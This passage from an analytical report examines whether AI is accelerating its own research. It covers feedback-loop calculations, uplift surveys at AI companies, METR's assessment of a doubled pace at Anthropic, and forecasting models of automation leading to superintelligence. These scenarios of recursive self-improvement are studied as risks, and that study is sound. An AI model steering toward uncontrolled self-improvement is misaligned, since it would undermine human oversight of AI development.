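The dates are only illustrative, because the 24 years come loosely from expert surveys and nobody has measured the value of a. But the scenarios show that the dates don't change dramatically when the reproduction number passes 1. In the third row, the number is only just above 1, and only for part of the way to AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than without feedback. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make AGI arrive much earlier. In every scenario the number eventually falls below 1 again, because progress gets harder without limit as AI approaches the frontier.

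### Forecasts over a few years

The next table compares the two continuous equations with a version of the first in which AI improves only every six months. The continuous curves start with the same growth rate and acceleration. In the last column, each generation adds an amount proportional to A^1.2, and the first generation doubles A.

| Months until A has grown | A^1.2, continuous | A × log A, continuous | A^1.2, six-month generations |
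|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10-fold | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000-fold | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| 1 million-fold | 43 | 61 | 66 |
| Infinitely | 46 | never | never |

For the first year and a half, the three curves are practically the same. This illustrates Ord's warning that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because the integral depends on how f(A) behaves at levels AI hasn't reached. It also means that whether there is a singularity matters little to a forecast of the first tenfold gain. Even for a thousandfold gain, the six-month generations delay it by only seven months, while lowering r from 1.2 to 1 in the continuous equation delays it by 25 months.

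Delays matter much more once software doubles faster than a company can build a new model. Forethought's simulation of full automation starts with a doubling time of 11.4 days. If later doublings shortened at the rate implied by r = 1.2, software in the continuous equation would reach infinity in 88 days, before a 100-day training run could finish. A forecast of years of progress within a few months therefore depends on either much shorter training runs or large gains from improvements that need no retraining.

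## Whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself

Progress can sustain itself only if each gain in AI software leads to further gains at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test of whether this already happens. Returns may rise or fall in later years, but the test needs only their values today. It follows a small gain in software efficiency once round the loop and multiplies three responses:

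return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first number, r, is the return to research. The second is how much research effort rises when a company's AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms get more efficient. The second and third multiply to give the elasticity of research input to A, so this is the same condition as before, r × (elasticity of research input to A) > 1. The quantity that links them, capability, can be measured with benchmarks.

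### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites an Epoch AI rule of thumb that a five-point gain goes with roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

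The calibration sets the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. The research effort figure is based on staff at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and AI computing capacity, which grew about 3.3-fold. The calibration gives no separate weight to compute for running AI researchers, because it was probably a small part of spending at the time.

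Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points. The product uses natural logarithms, so the figure that enters it is 6.5, the number of points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute.

With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, the product reaches 1 when one more ECI point raises research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. (The exact figure is closer to 17% when the gains compound point by point.) Anthropic would have met this condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

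The actual figure appears to be lower. Studies from early 2025 found no clear uplift, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude in spring 2026. A rise from 1 to 4 over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives a product of 0.56.

At that strength, a 10% gain in software efficiency adds 0.6 ECI points, which raises research effort by about 5.5% and eventually raises efficiency by another 5.5%. The next rounds add 3.1% and 1.7%. The total gain levels off at about 24%, so the loop more than doubles each improvement but does not sustain itself.

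In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from capability to the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the model.

### What would reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time until the product reaches 1.

| Input | Value used | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, a year | 3-fold | 7-fold |
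| Growth of research effort, a year | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | 4-fold | 12-fold |
| ECI points over which a fourfold uplift built up | 16 | 9 |

Anson Ho's published estimate of tenfold software progress a year exceeds the value in the first row and would put the return to research at 2.1 and the product at 1.18. But the inputs also have to fit the speed at which models have improved. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the calibration implies that the best ECI score should rise by about 17 points a year, close to the roughly 15 that Epoch AI has reported since April 2024. With tenfold software progress, the implied rise is 25 points. Matching the reported 15 would require lowering the response of capability from 6.5 to 3.9, which reduces the product to 0.7. Ho's estimate therefore narrows the gap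 but closes it only if training compute has grown by about 1.5-fold a year or less, rather than 4.5-fold.

The last row is harder to dismiss. The 9% is an average since early 2025, but the test depends on how much the latest point added. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each point's contribution had risen steadily from zero, with the same fourfold uplift overall, the latest point would have added twice the average and the product would be 1.13. Deciding between 0.56 and 1.13 would require measuring uplift for each new model with the same method.

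Other corrections lower the product. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a fourfold uplift in what people produce raises research effort by less than fourfold. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight, fourfold output per person raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the product drops to 0.19.

Spending gives a separate way to check whether the loop can sustain itself. If a company divides its research budget well, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to about 15–30% more AI labour. With those figures, the product can't reach 1 until running AI researchers takes up at least half of the research budget.

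OpenAI was probably well short of that in August. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumed for the speedrun, $600 is half a day's pay. If salaries made up a third of the budget before agents, agents now account for about 14% of it, and the product lies between 0.14 and 0.28. OpenAI's researchers surely cost more than $150 an hour, which would lower both figures. But spending on agents had roughly quadrupled since early July, so any such figure goes out of date quickly.

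The calibration also omits a second loop, in which better software makes AI cheaper to run, so the same machines supply more AI labour. If running costs fall as fast as training costs and AI labour is 14% of the budget, this loop adds 0.14 to the product. Returns faded quickly in METR's speedrun tests, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that the loop is weak for now.

### Time saved and research done

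Most of the uncertainty comes from the uplift figure, and nearly all the evidence for that figure is self-reported. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have found worthwhile, such as writing an analysis script that takes ten minutes with AI but wasn't worth the hour it would have taken without it. In identically worded questions about value at different dates, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

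Studies that timed developers found smaller effects. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025, according to METR (2026). In a later study, some of the same developers were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited developers were 4% faster, though neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thinks these later figures understate the gain, because the tasks and developers that benefit most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment.

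The fourfold figure comes from a poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In March 2026, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and its framing.

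Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure is a count, not a survey estimate, but the company says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies an uplift of more than 2 in a researcher's total output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. At an uplift of 2, the product in the local test would be 0.28, even before any allowance for compute.

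### Judgement and unsupervised work

More code would help less if people still had to make every decision about what to try. To test whether Claude could make such decisions, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It favored the model 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

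These moments were chosen because the person had gone wrong. On another 127 moments where the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models is informative, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

Claude does much better when somebody else has set the goal. On a standard task of speeding up the code that trains a small model, its average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In an AI safety project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a team of agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement for about $18,000, compared with 23% for two people working for a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

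The broadest evidence is Anthropic's index of its own research work. By that index, Claude did 1% of the work in March 2026 while people gave it no more than broad oversight, and by August its share had reached 26%. Naam adds that models at least collaborated on more than 90% of tasks and completed none with full autonomy. Anthropic was rating its own work, and it used its own models to do so. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. A company that handed 26% of its research to AI would score 26% even if the AI worked no faster or more cheaply than people.

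OpenAI's figures look less impressive because they count how often a model finishes a research task without help. Its models did so on 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam reports that the models' 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and no higher in July than on average. On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon is about three hours.

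The gap is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how long AI can work unaided on real research. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because if a researcher has to step in once during a four-hour task, OpenAI's measure counts it as a failure, even though the model may have saved most of the four hours. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which could keep the success rate flat.

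### A doubled pace at Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether AI itself is improving faster. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed six weeks later. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate,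 which is that growth on Anthropic's own version of the ECI since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At first, in late 2025, other factors probably mattered more than AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

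The estimate also depends on which models are included and how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It also notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

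The result still improves on the staff polls, because it measures what the research produced. It also allows a rough check on the staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress is about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. If half of progress used to come from growing compute, and compute has kept growing at the same rate, software progress must be about 2.4 times as fast. That requires 2.4 times the research effort if doubling effort doubles the pace (λ = 1), or 4.4 times if duplicated work lowers λ to 0.6. The fourfold estimate therefore no longer looks absurd, at least for the newest models.

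A doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop sustains itself, because a loop below the threshold also multiplies the effect of growing staff and compute. Let L be the product in the local test. With a return to research of 1 and L held constant, software progress settles at

growth of efficiency = (growth of research inputs other than AI + L × growth of training compute) ÷ (1 − L)

Before AI helped, efficiency tripled each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, or 1.10 and 1.50 as continuously compounded rates. At L = 0.56, efficiency growth eventually rises to a rate of about 4.45 a year. With the 1.50 from compute, the total is 5.95, so overall progress settles at 2.3 times its old rate of 2.60. METR's finding is therefore about what one would expect from a loop with little more than half the strength it needs to sustain itself, though a stronger loop that started only recently would have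 produced the same results so far.

The most recent evidence on uplift comes from informal Slack polls at the company. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would pass the local test if the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5 and the gain applied to research effort as a whole. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

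METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and changed its mind several times during the investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, went further and thought the evidence showed that the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

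### Several times too weak, or nearly there

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The local test gives almost exactly that range if labour has a weight of one third and the true uplift is between 2 and 4. The gap between Naam's figure and the 0.56 of Cunningham and colleagues is therefore no larger than the effect of choosing whether to count people's output or all of research.

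He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, and progress to be very rapid by the standards of other technologies, but he doubts there will be a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog Noahpinion, lists his main arguments: AI automates only short pieces of research, each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money, and progress hasn't yet accelerated. METR's assessment counts against only the last argument, and only when progress is measured on Anthropic's index with unreleased models included.

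The same article covers two other positions. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and conclude from a model of the loop that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where within about three years AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. He argues that in both fields persistence helps and a system can check its answers over thousands of attempts. But unlike checking a proof, checking whether a change improves a frontier model can require a large training run.

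Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, agree with Naam that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold. Unlike Naam, they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They consider four frictions that could keep the loop below the threshold.

They are most optimistic about the first, diminishing returns. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research and calculate that, after full automation and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The local test uses a return of 1. Using 1.9 instead would by itself raise the product from 0.56 to 1.07, but that comparison is too generous because the higher estimates leave out the growth in compute.

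The second friction is compute and data. How much compute slows the loop depends on the dispute over near-frontier experiments, where Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. On data, they expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding because a program can check the results, and AI research partly shares this advantage. In biology, feedback comes from slow and costly laboratory work, so an acceleration might be limited to subjects where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from better filtering of web pages to exercises written for later training. It seems that a company can gain from better filtering only once, but AI systems could help design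 better exercises for their successors.

The third friction is that some tasks are hard to automate. Here they rely on the theoretical result of Davidson and colleagues about automation that is fast enough. The fourth is slow processes such as training runs. They find no direct evidence on this friction, and they don't know how far a company could avoid retraining by improving an existing model.

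Their case is therefore strongest on the friction for which researchers have the most data. For the other frictions, it relies on what is possible. This supports taking an explosion seriously, as they ask policymakers to do, but it doesn't support predicting a date. They also add little to the calibration on how strong the loop is today.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that effective training compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. ECI points rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective training compute, so METR's later estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate with an interval up to 2.8, is already a good part of the way to a threefold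 speedup. However, that estimate covers only one company and is based on an index the company designed.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. Forecasters inside AI companies expect more. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

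Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 rated this a "severe and urgent" risk. Their agreement about what could happen is little evidence of how strong the loop is now, since Naam could agree with them and still expect no explosion soon.

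## Dating automation from the growth of computing power

AI can come to do nearly all AI research even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, because companies keep buying compute. Several models therefore estimate the date of automation from effective training compute, which is the compute used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They assume that a given amount of effective training compute always automates the same share of research. The date depends on how fast effective training compute grows and how much automation adds to that growth.

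### Davidson's model of 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably automate it within a year and have enough compute to replace everyone doing it. Davidson extended an earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, which estimated how much compute training human-level AI would take with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms and chips improve on a fixed timetable, whereas in Davidson's model AI speeds up both, as well as the economic growth that pays for them.

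One input to the model is the gap in effective training compute between the two levels of AI. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that closing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or nearly a 100,000-fold increase. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggested only about 100-fold. His best guess was 10,000-fold, but he considered anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold plausible.

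Without help from AI, rising investment would close a 10,000-fold gap in effective training compute in about eight years. This compute would grow fivefold a year at first, while companies devoted a growing fraction of the world's AI chips to their largest training run, and 2.5-fold a year once that fraction stopped rising. A more careful version of this estimate, with additional bottlenecks, gives 12 years, or five if AI automates research and other work.

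That is about 2.5 times as fast, and a simple calculation gives the same factor. Suppose the automated share rises evenly with the logarithm of effective training compute, and that automating a share f of tasks makes progress 1/(1 − f) times as fast because people can concentrate on the rest. Each step then takes (1 − f) times as long as it would without automation. Between 20% and 100% automation, (1 − f) averages 0.4, so 12 years becomes 4.8. Davidson's equations allow larger gains. He set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.67, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, depending on how much AI labour is available.

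Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of simulations ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because Davidson excluded combinations of inputs under which AI could already have done more than 1% of the economy's tasks, which reduced the median gap to about 2,000-fold. For tasks in software and hardware research, the median was longer, at 4.3 years, because AI reaches 20% of those tasks earlier, when progress is slower.

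If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a larger gap makes the crossing slower but full automation sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to help. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that shortening the crossing by two years delays full automation by three years. The gradual and threshold rules compared earlier behaved the same way when they were set to match at a future level of AI.

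Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. That rested on a guess that training an AI capable of this with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 operations. Lowering the guess to 10^31 moved the median to 2033. Davidson found that the training requirement also affected the speed of the transition to full automation more than any other input.

Several of the growth rates are now out of date. The table compares the rates Davidson expected once investors recognized AI's potential with recent figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

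| Growth per year | Davidson, 2023 | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Research labour | 1.3-fold | 2- to 3-fold |
| Total AI compute | 1.6-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Effective training compute of the largest run | 5-fold, later 2.5-fold | 13.5-fold |

At 13.5-fold a year, effective training compute grows 10,000-fold in three and a half years, not counting any further speed-up from automation. That pace may not last, because part of it comes from rising spending, which can't keep multiplying.

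The starting point has also moved since 2023, when Davidson judged that AI could do less than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks. METR's estimate for AI research, mentioned earlier, was a quarter to a half of the work by January 2026. If AI passed 20% of research tasks in mid-2025, Davidson's median of 4.3 years from that point puts full automation of research in late 2029, and the middle 80% of his simulations run from 2027 to 2040. This applies the model loosely, because his simulations assumed lower values for most of the growth rates.

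### A model with eight parameters

METR's model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, covers AI research alone. Kwa wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, the subject of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and of the next section, which has 33 parameters. His has eight. In the notation used so far, and leaving out a constant, it consists of two equations:

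growth rate of A = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ A^β

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × A))^v)

The first is Jones's equation with two research inputs, labour and compute, instead of one. A is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and f is the automated share. C is compute, with a single growth path for both training and experiments. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, respectively.

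The second equation converts effective training compute, C × A, into an automated share. The share follows an S-shaped curve that passes 50% when C × A equals E, and v sets how steep the curve is. With v in the middle of METR's range, a 17-fold increase in effective training compute raises the share from 50% to 73%. Further 17-fold increases raise it to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%, but it never reaches 100%. In the upper part of the curve, each 17-fold increase automates about the same fraction of the remaining work, much as in Tadepalli's model.

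Nobody can observe E directly, so Kwa infers it from present uplift. He assumes that σ between tasks is 0 and that AI does its tasks fast enough that they never hold up the rest. AI then helps only by freeing people for the remaining tasks, and the automated share is 1 − 1/uplift. His range for this share in January 2026, a quarter to a half, corresponds to an uplift between 1.33 and 2.

The model treats the freed labour as more researchers working in parallel rather than faster researchers, and discounts it heavily. The middle value of α is about 0.21, so doubling research labour speeds up progress by only 16%. Using 100 times as much labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while using ten times as much compute makes it nearly five times as fast.

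Kwa calls most of the remaining inputs educated guesses. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its annual growth slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032 according to the summary, or in mid-2032 according to a later passage. In most simulations, software efficiency rises 1,000-fold to 10 million-fold by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

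### One run, year by year

The next table shows the results of the two equations when every uncertain input is set to the middle of METR's range and compute doubles in 2029. All figures except the automated share are multiples of their January 2026 levels.

| January | Compute | Software efficiency | Research output | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2027 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 59% |
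| 2028 | 6.8 | 19 | 6.2 | 77% |
| 2029 | 18 | 83 | 16 | 89% |
| 2030 | 35 | 300 | 30 | 94% |
| 2031 | 70 | 930 | 56 | 97% |
| 2032 | 137 | 2,600 | 103 | 98% |
| 2033 | 265 | 6,900 | 186 | just under 99% |

AI reaches parity, meaning it can do half of the tasks, around August 2026 and reaches 99% automation in February 2033. By the start of 2035, software efficiency has risen about 44,000-fold and research output nearly 600-fold, both well inside METR's ranges.

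Automation accounts for surprisingly little of the 186-fold rise in research output by January 2033. Growing compute contributes a factor of 47, automation 2.4 and hiring 1.7. If AI's help to researchers had stayed at its January 2026 level throughout, the run would have taken only about nine months longer to reach 99%.

Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, so the feedback loop in this model is weak. A 1% gain in software efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of at most αv/β percent, which is 0.11% at the middle values and 0.78% with the most favourable value of every input. The further gain would have to be at least 1% for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 0.56% today, several times the middle value here. Kwa also left out superhuman research judgement, which could make the later stages much faster. The model is therefore better suited to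 studying whether automation would arrive without an explosion than whether an explosion would follow.

Software progress in the run also slows, from fivefold a year at the start to just over fourfold by 2027 and 2.6-fold by 2033. Progress at one company has so far sped up instead. In a later assessment, METR found that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration.

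### What moves the date

Changing one input of the same run at a time gives the following dates.

| Input changed | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
| Steepest curve (4.5-fold more effective compute takes the share from 50% to 73%) | End of 2028 |
| Flattest curve (67-fold more) | Early 2038 |
| Ideas get harder to find slowly (β = 0.3) | Early 2030 |
| Ideas get harder to find quickly (β = 1) | Mid-2035 |
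| Uplift of 1.33 in January 2026 | Early 2034 |
| Uplift of 2 | Early 2032 |
| Uplift of 4 | Spring 2030 |
| Compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year after 2028 | Early 2032 |
| Compute stops growing in January 2029 | 2070s |

METR's sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter, draws the others at random and takes the median date. It also finds that the steepness of the curve and β matter most. The median stays before 2036 unless going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold efficiency gain. With β at 0.9 the median is 2034, so it falls after 2036 only if the curve is flat and ideas quickly get harder to find. The relative weight of labour and compute makes little difference, because both grow fast.

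Varying present uplift across METR's range moves the date by only two years, but the true uplift may lie outside that range. The run implies an uplift of about 1.9 by mid-2026. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold uplift in March, and METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows how an eightfold rise in code output could correspond to an uplift of 2.8. The staff estimate is probably too high for the industry as a whole, but a starting uplift of 4 would bring the date forward by almost three years.

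The last row of the table is the most extreme and the least visible in METR's results. Every simulation uses the same schedule for compute, so the spread of dates doesn't include uncertainty about chip supply, power or investment. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless companies deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new things worth spending on. This is a large exception because the model's forecast depends mostly on growth in compute.

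### Replies to the model

One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied online that Kwa's model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than the model's results would suggest. The probability is so high largely because the model sets hard limits on each input. With the other inputs at their middle values, even the flattest curve that METR allows reaches 99% in 2038, so automation misses 2040 only if several inputs take unfavourable values at once. The real curve could be flatter than METR allows, or it could level off at 95% because the last tasks are of a different kind.

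The same developer doubted that uplift is easier to estimate than the time horizon. Kwa avoided time horizons because one assumption about their trend could move the AI Futures Model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He argued that even rough guesses about uplift should already make the later dates seem less likely, though he still gave them some weight. If AI had automated at most 20% of research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the automation curve must be fairly steep.

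The steepness depends on how much effective training compute grew during that year, which weakens the argument considerably. Kwa's reply used a 45-fold increase, which implies that going from 50% to 73% takes at most a 77-fold increase. The growth rates in his own model give 13-fold a year, and the same calculation then yields at most 19-fold. A 77-fold increase lies beyond the flat end of METR's range, while 19-fold is near the middle. Even with a good measure of uplift, a forecaster would also need to know how fast algorithms are improving. The developer also objected that there is too little evidence about present uplift, or its trend, to narrow the forecast much yet. The two agreed that uplift might become the better guide by the end of 2026.

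Another reader tested how easily labour can replace compute for experiments, an assumption that economists usually consider crucial. METR's equation sets this elasticity of substitution at 1. The reader allowed for bottlenecks, up to the extreme case in which the scarcer input alone limits research, and found that this delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. The delay is probably so short because, in the run above, compute grows 265-fold by 2033 and research labour, counting both hiring and automation, grows about 700-fold, so neither input becomes very scarce relative to the other. Bottlenecks would matter far more if AI labour multiplied while compute stood still, as in scenarios of a software intelligence explosion.

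The reader then switched off algorithmic progress altogether, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 from compute growth alone. The reader concluded that the shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth of compute account for much of the result. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas for measuring it. His suggestions included repeating the same uplift study over several years and giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones. The model can hardly be tested against past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

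Forecasts from later in 2026 put more probability on early dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. In Kwa's model, automation never reaches 100%, and among the single changes in the table, only the steepest curve brings it to 99% by the end of 2028. A forecaster who considers full automation by then that likely must expect a steeper curve, faster growth in effective training compute, or a contribution from AI research judgement that Kwa's model leaves out.

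## Dating automation from coding skill and research judgement

Kwa's model treats AI research as a single kind of work, while the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides it into coding and "research taste", which means setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In this model, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches and overtakes people at research taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleague Eli Lifland each enter their own estimates into the model, then use their judgement to adjust the resulting dates.

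### Five milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all human coders at a leading AI company, using 5% of its compute, and get as much done as those coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the research taste of a staff who are all as good as the company's best researcher, using 1% of its compute |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
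| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Each definition describes what an AI could do in today's world, so the standard doesn't rise as technology improves. TED-AI, for example, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources.

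The model places the best researcher about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and assumes that this person's experiments are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor, the AI's experiments would be about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. A survey of 12 people roughly supports a constant factor within the human range, but nobody has data beyond that range.

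Research taste multiplies the value of whatever experiments a company can run:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Research effort then takes the place of R^λ in Jones's equation.

Until the automated coder arrives, AI speeds up progress mainly by adding coding labour. According to a summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, σ between coding tasks is about 0.33, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much, because adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns. Because σ between coding labour and experiment compute is about 0.87, even unlimited coding labour could speed up research only by a fixed factor, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

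Research taste matters more once AI does all the coding. In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average taste of whoever remains. The average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI has better taste than most of the staff.

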